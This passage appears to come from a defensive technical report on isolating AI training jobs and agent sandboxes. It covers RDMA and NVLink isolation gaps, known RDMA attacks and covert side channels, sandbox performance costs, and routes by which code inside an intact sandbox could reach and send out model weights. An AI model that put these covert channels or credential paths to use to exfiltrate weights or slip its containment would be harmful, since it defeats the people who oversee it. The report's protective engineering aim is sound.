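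An operator can also divide a domain into partitions, which the switches enforce. NVIDIA says that each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time and that partitions don't share NVLink connections. But NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes a default partition in which all the domain's GPUs can communicate, so an operator must create others to separate teams. Changing partitions disrupts running jobs, and NVIDIA advises operators to set aside a maintenance window. Partitions therefore suit teams that keep the same machines for weeks better than jobs that change every hour.

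IMEX is easier to set up for each job. Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* describes a driver that by default starts a separate group of IMEX services for each multi-machine job. NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* describes a similar option for Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters. An AWS set-up script requires that jobs not share machines, because restarting IMEX for one job would disrupt any others on the same machines.

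IMEX can run inside guest virtual machines, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started with IMEX*. A job that takes over its guest's kernel could also control that guest's IMEX service. The operator should rely on the switches' partitions to separate teams that don't trust each other, and use IMEX only to organize sharing within a team. A job that doesn't use NVLink between machines doesn't need IMEX, according to CoreWeave, an AI cloud company.

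### How RDMA bypasses the kernel

Most clusters connect their hosts with network cards. A program normally sends data by making a system call, and the kernel divides the data into packets and passes them to the card. A firewall in the kernel can examine every packet. Under gVisor, the sentry normally does the kernel's part.

RDMA uses the kernel to set up a connection but not to send data:

1. The program asks the kernel to register a region of memory. The kernel pins the memory, and the network card issues a key for it.
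2. The program asks the kernel to create a queue pair, the card's term for one end of a connection.
3. The two programs exchange their addresses, connection numbers and keys, often over an ordinary network connection.
4. To send data, the program writes a request into its queue and notifies the card by writing to a register mapped into the program's memory. It makes no system call.
5. The card fetches the data by DMA and sends it. The card at the other end checks the connection number and the key, then writes the data directly into the other program's memory.

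With GPUDirect RDMA, the registered memory is on the GPU, so the data doesn't pass through the host's main memory either.

The kernel can refuse to create an RDMA connection, but it can't inspect the traffic afterwards. *RDNet* (You, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that the software that manages container networks can't monitor RDMA for this reason. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) makes the same point about the operating system's access controls, and notes that RoCE v2, the most common version of RDMA for Ethernet, has no built-in encryption.

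Untrusted code could use RDMA to steal model weights. Copying the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model over a 100 Gb/s card would take about a second, and the transfer would bypass any firewall on the host. The thief would still need a cooperating receiver on the same RDMA network, which usually has no connection to the internet.

RDMA can also fail without causing an error, because NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, uses ordinary TCP connections if it can't find a working RDMA device. This happened in early tests for *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), where RDMA later made exchanges of small and medium-sized messages substantially faster. A job in a sandbox that hides the RDMA device may therefore run, but slowly, so operators should check NCCL's log to see which connection it used.

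### Partition keys, virtual functions and EFA

Because the host's kernel doesn't see RDMA traffic, the network cards and switches have to enforce the limits on it.

InfiniBand, a type of network designed for RDMA, uses partition keys to separate groups of machines. Every packet carries a key, and a card rejects packets whose key doesn't match one on its list. A central program called the subnet manager distributes the lists. By default, NVIDIA's management software makes every card a full member of one shared partition, so all machines can communicate until an administrator changes this. Partition keys don't separate two jobs in the same partition.

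Jobs on one host may also share a network card. The documentation for OKD, an open-source version of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, lists three ways to give containers RDMA. Several containers can share one device, one container can have a whole device, or the operator can divide the card with SR-IOV, a PCI feature. SR-IOV creates virtual functions, like those that newer vGPUs use, and the operator can assign them to different containers or virtual machines.

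Virtual functions still share the card's internal caches. Wang and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a job created 100 queue pairs on a shared card. A neighbouring job's speed fell from 91.5 to 3.3 Gb/s, although total traffic was only 38 Gb/s. The attacker's connection data had pushed the neighbour's out of a small cache, so the card had to reload the neighbour's data from main memory. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SR-IOV does not prevent this. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) demonstrated similar attacks between containers on a newer card, NVIDIA's BlueField-3.

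Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the slowdown by limiting how many queue pairs each job can create. But the checks run inside the job's own process, where hostile code can tamper with them, and the researchers describe the system as a way to contain excessive use, not as a security boundary. It also can't help when a virtual machine controls a network card directly, because the set-up commands never reach the host's software. The simplest protection is to give each job its own network cards, which is often practical on large training hosts because many have one card for every GPU.

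AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) lets programs send data without using the guest's kernel, as other RDMA cards do. It uses AWS's own protocol, SRD, which spreads packets over many routes. *Reading OpenAI's MRC Through a UCCL Lens* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) compares SRD with MRC, a newer protocol from OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers for training large models. AWS controls the hardware behind an EFA, so even if an attacker has taken over the guest, AWS can apply its rules about which machines may communicate.

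### Weaknesses in RDMA's own checks

A program that knows the key and address of an RDMA memory region can read or write it without further authentication, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025). *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that three generations of Mellanox cards, then the most popular, issued keys in a predictable sequence, which made them easy to guess.

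*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov et al., 2021) showed that attackers could get unauthorized access to memory and disrupt connections. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) showed that an ordinary user could insert packets into any RDMA connection on a shared card, including the kernel's.

The attack in *NeVerMore* exploited two design flaws. The cards let a user create a second connection to the same destination as someone else's, and packets didn't identify the connection they came from. The receiving card therefore couldn't distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's. The attacker also needed the victim's connection number, which was predictable because the cards assigned numbers in order and started from the same value after every restart. Encrypting the link with IPsec, a standard for secure network connections, didn't stop the attack, because the attacker's packets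 went through the same encrypted link.

Taranov and colleagues used this to read and change data on remote disks without permission. If the example job's checkpoints were on such a disk, another job on the same host might be able to alter them without escaping its container.

These attacks assume that the attacker and victim share a network card without virtualization. Separate virtual functions should prevent the version described above, because the receiving card also checks the sender's network address. But some of the other attacks need only administrator access on another machine and an unencrypted network. A job that takes over its guest's kernel may have equivalent control over the guest's network card, so the host or the network switches should stop guests from sending packets with false source addresses.

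Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues had earlier proposed sRDMA, a protocol in which the network cards encrypt and authenticate each message. Until a cluster has similar protection, operators should assume that anyone who can send arbitrary packets on the RDMA network may be able to interfere with other jobs.

### Direct transfers between devices

GPUDirect RDMA works best when the network card and GPU exchange data directly. Both often connect to the same PCIe switch, which can pass data between them without involving the rest of the host. The IOMMU is beyond the switch, near the main processor, so these transfers bypass it.

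With Access Control Services (ACS) on, the data instead travels up to the IOMMU and back down to the other device. This stops a guest's GPU from reaching another guest's network card, but the longer route adds delay and uses the connection between the switch and the processor.

Suppose two GPUs and two 400 Gb/s network cards share a PCIe switch, and each GPU sends 50 GB/s to its own card. Without ACS, the two streams go straight across the switch. With ACS, they need a combined 100 GB/s on the switch's upstream link, which carries about 55 GB/s, so each runs at roughly half speed.

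Operators of trusted clusters therefore often turn ACS off. ACS should stay on for untrusted code in virtual machines unless one guest has every device on the switch. Even then, the operator has to check that the devices can't reach anything outside the guest.

Address Translation Services (ATS) can recover some of the speed. The device gets an address translation from the IOMMU in advance, stores it, and marks later requests as already translated. A suitable switch can then send these requests directly to the other device.

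The host has to trust the device to use this mark correctly. Malicious firmware could mark any address as translated and reach memory that the IOMMU would normally block. An attacker who controls only the guest's driver may not be able to do this, because the device's hardware and firmware handle the translations. But with ATS on, the job's isolation also depends on the firmware.

Some systems have this kind of trust built in; Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that the processor-GPU link in NVIDIA's GH200 supports ATS. Operators of these machines should be especially careful to check GPU firmware between users.

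### Side channels over the links

Jobs on separate GPUs can affect each other's speed if they share a link. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) used congestion on NVLink to send 45,500 bits per second between two GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) increased this to about 70,600 bits per second, with an error rate of 4.8%. At that speed, sending a 1,000-character access token takes about a tenth of a second.

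*NVBleed* also describes attacks that need no cooperation from the victim. The researchers measured delays and read the GPU's traffic counters to identify which of 18 programs was running on a neighbouring GPU, with about 98% accuracy. In another test, they identified which of 50 cartoon characters the neighbouring GPU was drawing.

One test used two virtual machines with two GPUs each. An NVLink connection joined the two pairs, but neither guest was using it. The attacker's guest could still identify the cartoon characters by reading the counters on its own GPU, scoring about 89% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. NVIDIA's drivers can restrict access to these counters, but the attacker could get around this by installing an older driver in its own guest.

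The researchers rented a single four-GPU machine from Google and created both virtual machines inside it, so this result does not show that one cloud customer can spy on another. They also tested only P100 and V100 GPUs with direct connections, and left NVSwitch for later work. NVIDIA has since said that untrusted customers don't share NVLink connections. Operators who divide their own hosts should turn off any link that joins two guests.

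Turning off NVLink doesn't remove every channel. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one between GPUs with no NVLink. When a GPU's DMA touches many different parts of main memory, the IOMMU must look up many addresses in tables that are also in main memory. This slows another GPU's memory reads enough for a job on that GPU to detect.

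Two cooperating jobs could send only 20 bits per second this way, so the same access token would take almost seven minutes to send. But a job could estimate the length of a neighbouring language model's answers very accurately, and often tell whether the model had refused a request. This worked when the model constantly moved data to main memory. A typical production set-up, which moved data in short bursts, did not leak enough to measure.

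The signal disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU, but switching it off would remove a far more important protection. Putting the two jobs' memory on different memory controllers almost eliminated the leak. On a host with two processors, an operator can do this by giving each team the GPUs and memory attached to a different processor.

### Which jobs each runtime can serve

gVisor has recently made progress with RDMA. According to gVisor's *RDMA Support*, a component called rdmaproxy now forwards a job's set-up commands to the RDMA driver on the host, much as nvproxy does for GPUs. Training jobs can use NCCL across several machines, and GPUDirect RDMA works too. rdmaproxy supports Mellanox ConnectX cards and AWS's EFA, and needs version 5.12 or later of the host's Linux kernel.

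The host's RDMA driver therefore becomes another target for an attacker, and the data still bypasses the sentry's network code. RoCE cards also require a host setting, the default on most systems, under which network namespaces don't separate RDMA devices. This leaves the operator with one less barrier between jobs.

The most important limitation is that rdmaproxy works only if the RDMA devices belong to the sandbox's first container. In a Kubernetes pod, the first container is normally a small helper, and the training script runs in another. According to the gVisor project, gVisor doesn't support that arrangement yet.

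Google Cloud still lists RDMA and IMEX as features that may not work in GKE Sandbox, and says it will add GPU features according to customers' needs. The hardware is not the obstacle, since Kubernetes' *GKE and GPUDirect RDMA with DRA* explains how to use GPUDirect RDMA on two of Google's GPU machine types, though it doesn't mention a sandbox. Modal offers both gVisor sandboxes and RDMA clusters, but doesn't say in its description that customers can combine them.

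With Kata, an operator can pass a network card or a virtual function to the guest through VFIO, alongside the GPUs. This works for virtual machines in general. NVIDIA describes guests with GPUs and SR-IOV InfiniBand on OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, and NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* covers support for vGPU guests. However, Ubicloud's account covers only a single host, and none of these sources measures a large training job across several Kata guests. An operator should run that test before choosing Kata for such jobs.

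The guest's virtual PCI layout can also affect speed. NCCL uses it to find the network card closest to each GPU, and may use a slow route if the layout doesn't show this. QEMU can reproduce more of the host's layout than Cloud Hypervisor, whose simpler layout prevented CUDA from starting on Ubicloud's B200s. Cloud Hypervisor can still pass network cards through, so it remains an option for older GPUs if the operator gives NCCL a description of the real layout.

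| Job | gVisor | Kata with QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two to eight GPUs on one host | Yes, through the host's driver | Yes, with partitions or all eight GPUs in one guest | No |
| Several hosts with RDMA | Yes on supported cards, but not in ordinary Kubernetes pods | Possible with network card passthrough, but needs testing | No |
| Several hosts with NVLink and IMEX | Not by default in GKE Sandbox | Possible in principle, because IMEX can run in guests | No |

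The example job, with four GPUs on each of two hosts, is close to the limit of what these runtimes can handle. Under Kata, it needs a four-GPU partition and its own network cards on each host. Under gVisor, it can use RDMA if the operator starts its containers without Kubernetes. In GKE Sandbox, it would probably have to use TCP, which may be acceptable for a short test but not for weeks of training.

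## What sandboxing costs in speed and start-up time

A sandboxed runtime slows some operations and leaves others at full speed, so the overall slowdown depends on how a job spends its time. The same sandbox can double one program's running time and barely affect another's.

### How a slow operation affects the whole job

Suppose a job takes time T in an ordinary container and spends a share f of that time on one kind of operation, such as opening files. If a sandbox makes the operation s times slower, that part takes sfT instead of fT. The rest still takes (1 − f)T. Adding the two parts and dividing by T gives the slowdown of the whole job:

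T′/T = 1 + f(s − 1)

If a sandbox makes system calls take three times as long, a training loop that normally spends 2% of its time on them takes 4% longer. A data-preparation job that spends 30% of its time on them takes 60% longer.

The formula holds only if the job waits for the slow operation, but training software usually prepares the next batch of examples while the GPU works on the current one. If the GPU needs 0.5 seconds per batch and preparing a batch takes 0.2 seconds, a sandbox can double the preparation time without slowing training. If it triples the preparation time to 0.6 seconds, the GPU has to wait and each step takes 20% longer. Using more processor cores for preparation may fix this.

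Start-up takes the same time however long a job runs, so it matters most for short jobs. KubeFM reports that Landon Clipp's first eight-GPU guests took 30 minutes to boot. That delay would add 150% to the length of a 20-minute test but only 0.15% to a two-week training run.

| Part of the job | gVisor | Kata and Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the main processor | Full speed | Close to full speed |
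| System calls | Slower, because the sentry intercepts them | Close to full speed, because the guest's kernel handles them |
| File access | Slower, especially for many small files | Depends on how the guest gets its files |
| Ordinary networking | Much slower under heavy traffic, because the sentry uses its own network code | Somewhat slower, because packets pass through a virtual network card |
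| Memory | Slower to allocate, then full speed | Depends on the virtual machine monitor |
| GPU computation | Full speed, but slower set-up commands | Full speed with passthrough, which Firecracker lacks |
| Start-up | Usually a fraction of a second longer | Up to about two seconds longer, or minutes with many GPUs |

### System calls and memory

In 2021, gVisor took about 800 nanoseconds to intercept a system call, compared with about 70 for a simple call on ordinary Linux, according to gVisor's account of its use at the Chinese payments company Ant (gVisor, 2021). At that rate, a program that makes 10,000 calls per second takes less than 1% longer to run, and one that makes 500,000 takes 40% longer.

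The cost also depends on which part of gVisor handles the call. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) built three versions of a simple call that reads the clock and timed them on a server with two eight-core Intel processors. The call took 0.29 microseconds in an ordinary container (Docker 18.09.3). With gVisor's KVM platform, it took 0.63 microseconds when the sentry handled it alone, 5.96 when the sentry called the host's kernel, and 45.5 when the sentry needed the gofer, the separate process for host files.

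The older ptrace platform took 9.23 microseconds per call even when the sentry handled the call alone. Systrap has since replaced ptrace as the default, so the ptrace results in older studies no longer apply to a normal installation. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) showed that systrap intercepts calls much faster than ptrace on an ordinary Google cloud machine.

Virtual machines largely avoid this slowdown. In *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025), Kata and Firecracker created new processes considerably faster than Docker. Their guest kernels probably do less work per call, since a virtual machine doesn't make the processor faster. Moore and Zenla work at Edera, which sells the system the paper promotes. They used an eight-core Intel server with 16 GB of memory, gave most tests four virtual processors, and averaged five runs.

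A configuration problem can make a sandbox look slower than it is. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, gVisor and Kata matched Docker to within 1%, but Firecracker ran at half the speed. Moore and Zenla blame the software that connected Firecracker to containerd, which probably used the four virtual processors badly. In a single-threaded version of the test, van Rijn and Rellermeyer found nearly equal speeds on every platform.

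gVisor does not slow reads and writes to memory a program already has, according to its *Performance Guide*. Allocating memory under gVisor is slower, and in 2019 a test program did so at 40% of the normal rate. Training programs tend to reserve large blocks and reuse them, so this affects short programs more. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer tested virtual machines and measured clearly slower memory with Firecracker but almost no slowdown with Kata on QEMU.

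### File access

gVisor's worst result in 2019 was for file access. Opening and closing a file on the host took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container, mainly because each request went through the gofer. A job that spends only 0.01% of its time opening files would still take just 2% longer, but a Python program that loads hundreds of small files at the start is likely to slow down more. Young and colleagues found that importing popular Python libraries usually took two to four times as long.

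gVisor was slow at small reads but became competitive when each read reached about 64 KB for files in the sandbox's own memory, or about 1 MB for files on the host. Packing training examples into a few large files therefore avoids much of the slowdown. In the same study, copying libraries into the sandbox's memory before the job started made imports 40% to 70% faster.

In 2021, van Rijn and Rellermeyer tested disk access on a server with two AMD processors. gVisor and Kata reached at most half the speed of the other platforms. At the time, both used 9P, an older file-sharing protocol. When the researchers switched Kata to virtio-fs, it matched the speed of an ordinary QEMU virtual machine.

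gVisor's file access has changed as well. It now has a mode called directfs, in which the sentry can open host files without asking the gofer each time, and it can keep a container's changes to its own files inside the sandbox. Google Cloud says that Cloud Run, its service for running customers' containers, has benefited from file-system improvements. A more recent figure comes from Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, which describes nine AI agents at a healthcare company. Reading files sequentially was about 20% to 40% slower under gVisor. That is far better than the 2019 results, but sequential reading is an easy case, and the figure says little about opening thousands of small files.

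File benchmarks are also easy to get wrong. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), a user reported that gVisor read and wrote files five to six times faster than an ordinary container. Zach Koopmans, a gVisor developer, replied that something must be wrong with the test, and that the performance guide was about six years old and predated systrap. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer had encountered a similar problem. The host cached files in memory even when the test program asked to bypass the cache, so they had to clear it before each run.

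### Ordinary networking

Van Rijn and Rellermeyer measured network throughput of 37.3 Gb/s without any isolation. Throughput was about 10% lower with Docker and about 25% lower with QEMU and Kata. gVisor's throughput was far lower, and its response times were three to four times those of the other platforms. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer attributed gVisor's poor results to its network code, which its developers had written from scratch and which lacked many of Linux's optimizations.

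gVisor can still be much slower than Docker when it uses Systrap, its current default platform. In Moore and Zenla's 2025 test of this setup, a small web server took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker to complete the same requests. This is close to a worst case, because the server does very little work between network operations.

When an AI agent calls a language model, the connection delay that gVisor adds is small compared with the model's response time. Maiti reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

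Training across several machines can fall anywhere between these cases. RDMA traffic bypasses gVisor's network code, but a job that has to use TCP sends all its network traffic through it. If the GPUs spend 10% of each step waiting for the network and the network becomes three times slower, the job takes 20% longer.

### Compiling code and other complete programs

Measurements of complete programs combine all these effects. AI agents compile code constantly, and compiling is a hard test for a sandbox because it opens many files and starts many processes. In 2024, the gVisor project published a breakdown of the time needed to build Abseil, a C++ library. Its figures imply that gVisor added about 23 seconds to a build that would otherwise take about 72, an increase of roughly a third.

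Moore and Zenla measured a larger penalty when they compiled the Linux kernel with eight parallel tasks. Their results imply that gVisor and Kata both took at least 1.6 times as long as Docker. Edera's product took 5% longer than Docker. This is useful evidence that a virtual machine can compile quickly, but someone without a stake in the product should repeat the comparison. Kata's result probably also depends on how the guest got its files in the test.

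Most programs make fewer system calls than a compiler does. At Ant, 70% of applications lost less than 1% of their speed under gVisor, and another 25% lost less than 3%. These figures are for the company's own services, which its engineers had time to tune.

### Starting a sandbox

Published start-up times vary widely because researchers start and stop timing at different points. Firecracker's advertised boot time is under 125 milliseconds. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer measured about 350 milliseconds, and argued that earlier tests had left out the work before the guest's kernel starts and after it signals that it is running. Moore and Zenla timed the complete start of a container and got 2.4 seconds.

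Moebius, Pfandzelter and Bermbach (2024), in *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?*, also tested many starts at once, on a small Intel computer with 64 GB of memory.

| Source | What was timed | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues | Creating and removing a container | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | – | – |
| van Rijn and Rellermeyer | Start to exit | 0.1 s | 0.19 s | 0.6 s | 0.35 s |
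| Moebius and colleagues | 100 small programs at once | 6.5 s | 7.5 s | – | 4.3 s |
| Moore and Zenla | Complete container start | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Google Cloud | Start on GKE | – | Under 0.2 s | 1–2 s | – |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. gVisor consistently starts a little more slowly than an ordinary container, and Kata takes noticeably longer. Firecracker's ranking depends on how it is launched. It started faster than ordinary containers in the test by Moebius and colleagues, who launched it directly with a prepared disk image, but was the slowest of the four in Moore and Zenla's test, which used containerd.

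Start-up time also depends on the program inside the sandbox. When Moebius and colleagues replaced the small compiled program with one that needed Node.js, a much larger program, 100 simultaneous starts took 16.7 seconds under gVisor and 6.4 seconds in ordinary containers. A Python script that imports PyTorch also has a lot to load, so an operator should measure how long the script takes to reach its first useful line, as well as how long the container takes to start.

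An operator can avoid much of this work by starting one sandbox, installing and loading the packages, and saving its complete state to files to restore later. According to *Blink and it's back* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), gVisor can restore a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory in 939 milliseconds from disk, or in 71 milliseconds if the files are already in the host's memory. This approach suits agents that run thousands of short tests on ordinary processors.

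### GPU computation without encryption

gVisor should have little effect on a GPU once a job is running, because most of the work bypasses the sentry. The set-up commands do go through nvproxy, but PyTorch keeps GPU memory for reuse, so a long job sends most of these commands near the beginning.

This is an inference from the design, because no public benchmark seems to compare the same GPU job in an ordinary container and under gVisor with nvproxy. gVisor's *Performance Guide* includes a machine-learning test with little overhead, but that test trained a model on the CPU with the old ptrace platform. It supports the claim about arithmetic but doesn't test nvproxy.

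Hivenet's *GPU VM vs bare metal* directly compares a virtual machine using passthrough with a physical machine, on a host with eight RTX 5090 consumer cards. AllReduce, the operation that combines gradients from all the GPUs, reached 19.25 GB/s on the physical machine and 19.34 GB/s in the virtual machine. The 0.5% difference is too small to be meaningful.

Hivenet, which rents out such virtual machines, ran the test. RTX 5090s also have no NVLink, so the result does not show how well a guest uses NVSwitch partitions or RDMA between hosts. AWS claims near-native processor and memory speed for its Nitro Sandboxes, according to Vaughan-Nichols, but those sandboxes can't use passthrough GPUs.

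No independent study appears to compare ordinary containers, gVisor and Kata on a large multi-GPU training job. An AI developer that wants a reliable figure has to run its own job for an hour or so under each runtime, with the same driver, GPUs and data.

### Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell

Confidential mode, which protects a job from its host, has a much clearer performance penalty. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) tested hosts with eight H200 GPUs (Hopper) or eight B300 GPUs (Blackwell). The guests had 128 virtual processors, NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 and PyTorch 2.11.0. For the comparison, they switched on Intel's TDX memory encryption and the GPUs' confidential mode together.

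| Model and GPUs | Training method | Loss of throughput | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | All weights | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | All weights | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each step involves less arithmetic but almost as much communication, so the fixed overhead of confidential mode takes up a larger share of the step's time.

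In confidential mode, arithmetic inside the GPU runs at full speed because data is not encrypted there. The delays come from moving data and commands in and out. The GPU can't read the guest's encrypted memory directly, so the processor first encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU reads it from there and decrypts it.

On the B300, this cut the fastest type of transfer from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11. Transfers from ordinary memory, which the operating system may move, fell only from 19.2 to 15 GB/s, so they are now faster. At these rates, loading 1 TB of weights over one connection takes about 67 seconds from ordinary memory, compared with 18 seconds by the usual method without confidential mode. Software that still uses the usual method in confidential mode would need up to four minutes.

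Telling a B300 to run one function also took longer, 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and a single training step can involve thousands of these commands. Programs can reduce the total delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. Exchanges between GPUs over NVLink each took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer. The increase was similar on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, so link encryption can't be the main cause.

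For models that answer users' requests, the slowdown depended heavily on the software. The time to generate each token rose by as little as 1% with software that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode. With vLLM, a popular program without those changes, it rose by about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% under light load. One reason is that vLLM waits for each token to arrive from the GPU before it prepares the next step, while the adapted programs do this waiting in a separate thread.

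NVIDIA says that Blackwell delivers nearly the same throughput in confidential mode as with the mode off. Verma and Drean show that well-adapted software can achieve this, but none of the training jobs they tested did. They work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services and so has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. However, each training figure comes from one run per mode, and they found no earlier public measurements for Blackwell to compare with theirs.

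### Failed jobs and engineering time

Speed tests leave out programs that don't work in the sandbox. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents by letting them write code and testing the results. Failures caused by the sandbox are especially harmful in this kind of training because the agent may be penalized for correct code.

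The engineers ran 74,379 programming tasks in both ordinary containers and gVisor, using only CPUs. At first, 86.78% passed in ordinary containers and 85.18% passed under gVisor. That difference amounts to about 16,000 more failures per million runs under gVisor. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%, slightly above that of ordinary containers.

Some failures came from features missing in gVisor, such as a system call for copying part of a file. Others were not gVisor's fault. One Android build often failed under gVisor because two of its tasks interfered with each other. gVisor's slower system calls made this existing bug more likely to show, but the build also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container.

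Another bug wasted processor time without making any task fail. The terminal program tmux used 96.6% of a processor core in each agent's container because gVisor changed a value that Linux leaves alone. The fix reduced this wasted usage to zero.

These results are good evidence that gVisor can run ordinary code reliably at scale. However, Tan and colleagues measured the final pass rate on the same tasks they had used to find the bugs, so new programs may reveal more. The work also took considerable effort. AI agents analysed thousands of differences, engineers reviewed more than 100 cases in depth, and gVisor's developers accepted more than ten fixes. A small team would benefit from those fixes but might not have time to investigate its own failures, particularly in GPU jobs, which the study did not cover.

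### Reserved memory and idle processor threads

On GKE, each microVM pod reserves a quarter of a virtual processor and 130 MiB of memory in addition to what the job uses. The overhead is trivial for one large job, but for 1,000 small agent sandboxes it totals 250 virtual processors and about 127 GiB of memory. gVisor has no fixed reservation, though its sentry uses more memory as a job opens more files and connections.

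Sandboxing can also leave paid-for processor threads idle. Many processors run two threads on each core, and code on one thread can sometimes extract secrets from the other through the hardware they share. Google therefore turns off the second thread by default on Intel machines with GKE Sandbox, but still charges for it. Customers of Google's standard service can turn it back on, and gVisor then relies on a Linux feature that keeps code from different sandboxes off the same core. AWS's Nitro Sandboxes have a similar drawback on machines with two threads per core.

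Running virtual machines may require a more expensive host. Moore and Zenla note that Amazon's physical servers start at more than $4 an hour, while its smallest virtual machine costs less than one cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the physical server is far larger, but a team that needs only a few small sandboxes may still have to pay for the whole server. Large GPU users often rent or own whole machines anyway.

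While operators wait for gVisor to support a new NVIDIA driver, they may also have to do without a faster library or a new GPU that needs that driver.

### Whether sandboxing is almost free for GPU work

Sandboxing probably adds little time to a long training run on one host. The job spends most of its time on GPU arithmetic, which neither gVisor nor passthrough slows, and even a 30-minute boot hardly matters over two weeks. However, the evidence for gVisor is indirect, and a script that reads millions of small files could be an exception.

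Sandboxing adds almost no overhead to training across several hosts, but only if RDMA works in the sandbox. If the job falls back to TCP, the network can easily add more overhead than all other sources combined, especially under gVisor.

gVisor suits short GPU tests better than Kata. Its start-up adds only a fraction of a second to an agent's two-minute test, while a Kata guest that needs two minutes to boot would double the total time. Operators can keep booted guests ready, but each one occupies its GPUs while it waits.

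The claim is wrong for data preparation, package installation and compiling, which can take a third longer or more. gVisor's *Production guide* advises against sandboxing every application, partly because of this overhead, but that advice is for software the operator already trusts. Untrusted code still needs to be isolated. A better way to save money is to do this work on machines without GPUs. If a one-hour preparation job takes 60% longer on an eight-GPU host, the GPUs sit idle for almost five additional GPU-hours.

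At the slowdowns Verma and Drean measured, confidential training would lengthen a two-week run that trains all of a model's weights to about 17 days on the H200s. An AI developer that uses its own machines and trusts their administrators can avoid this delay by using an ordinary virtual machine.

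## What code can still do inside an unbroken sandbox

A common argument for sandboxing has three steps:

1. The experiment code runs in a sandbox.
2. The sandbox holds, so the code can't break through its boundary.
3. Therefore, the code can't take the model weights.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A sandbox closes the routes through the host's kernel and other jobs' memory, but code that already has permission to read the weights can do so without using those routes. The argument works only if the operator gave the job no access to the weights or to anything that leads to them. The example job does have access, because its checkpoint directory contains weights.

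Indirect access is harder to spot. Suppose the job's token can't open the store that holds the weights of the company's best model, but it can read a folder of configuration files. One of those files contains a database password, and the database contains a key to the store. Each permission looks harmless, but together they give the job access to the weights. To check for this, an operator has to list everything the job can use directly, add whatever those things give access to, and repeat until the list stops growing. If the final list includes the weights, the job can reach them.

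### Files, tokens and the metadata address

Even if the sandbox boundary has no flaws, if the example job installs a poisoned package, that package can open the checkpoint directory just as the training script does.

A training job needs its starting model and somewhere to save checkpoints, but not the weights from the team's earlier runs. The operator can keep those weights in separate storage, mount the starting model read-only and provide an empty folder for new checkpoints. A read-only mount stops the job from changing the starting model but not from copying it, and no storage setting can hide weights from the job that has to train them.

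Separate storage gives little protection if the service-account token opens all of the team's files, because the package can then request the old weights over the network. The token should cover only the data and folders this job needs, and expire soon. Expiry mostly helps against tokens copied off the machine, because a two-week run has to renew its token many times and hostile code inside the job can use each new one.

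A credential proxy keeps keys out of the job. When Maiti audited the healthcare company's AI agents, one agent's start-up file contained 12 keys for outside services, including GitHub and Amazon's model service. Maiti's design moves such keys to a proxy, which is a small separate program. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key, forwards the requests and limits their size, rate and destination. A compromised agent can still make any request the proxy permits, but it can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

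Maiti's proxy runs in a second container in the agent's pod. Both gVisor and Kata normally put a whole pod in one sandbox, so their boundary doesn't separate the agent from the keys. A proxy in its own pod would be safer.

Cloud machines have another source of credentials, a metadata service that gives programs information about the machine, usually at 169.254.169.254. On many clouds, it also provides temporary credentials for the machine's own identity, which may have far more permissions than the job's token. Unless the operator blocks the address, a sandbox may forward requests to it like any other network traffic.

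GKE Sandbox restricts access to cluster metadata by default and lets operators give each pod its own cloud identity instead. Google Cloud still recommends a network rule that blocks the metadata server's address, because a malicious program could use it to learn the project's ID and the machine's name and location.

### Sending data out

An attacker can profit from the weights only if the package gets them out of the cluster. The main control against this is an outbound allowlist, which blocks traffic to every destination the operator hasn't approved.

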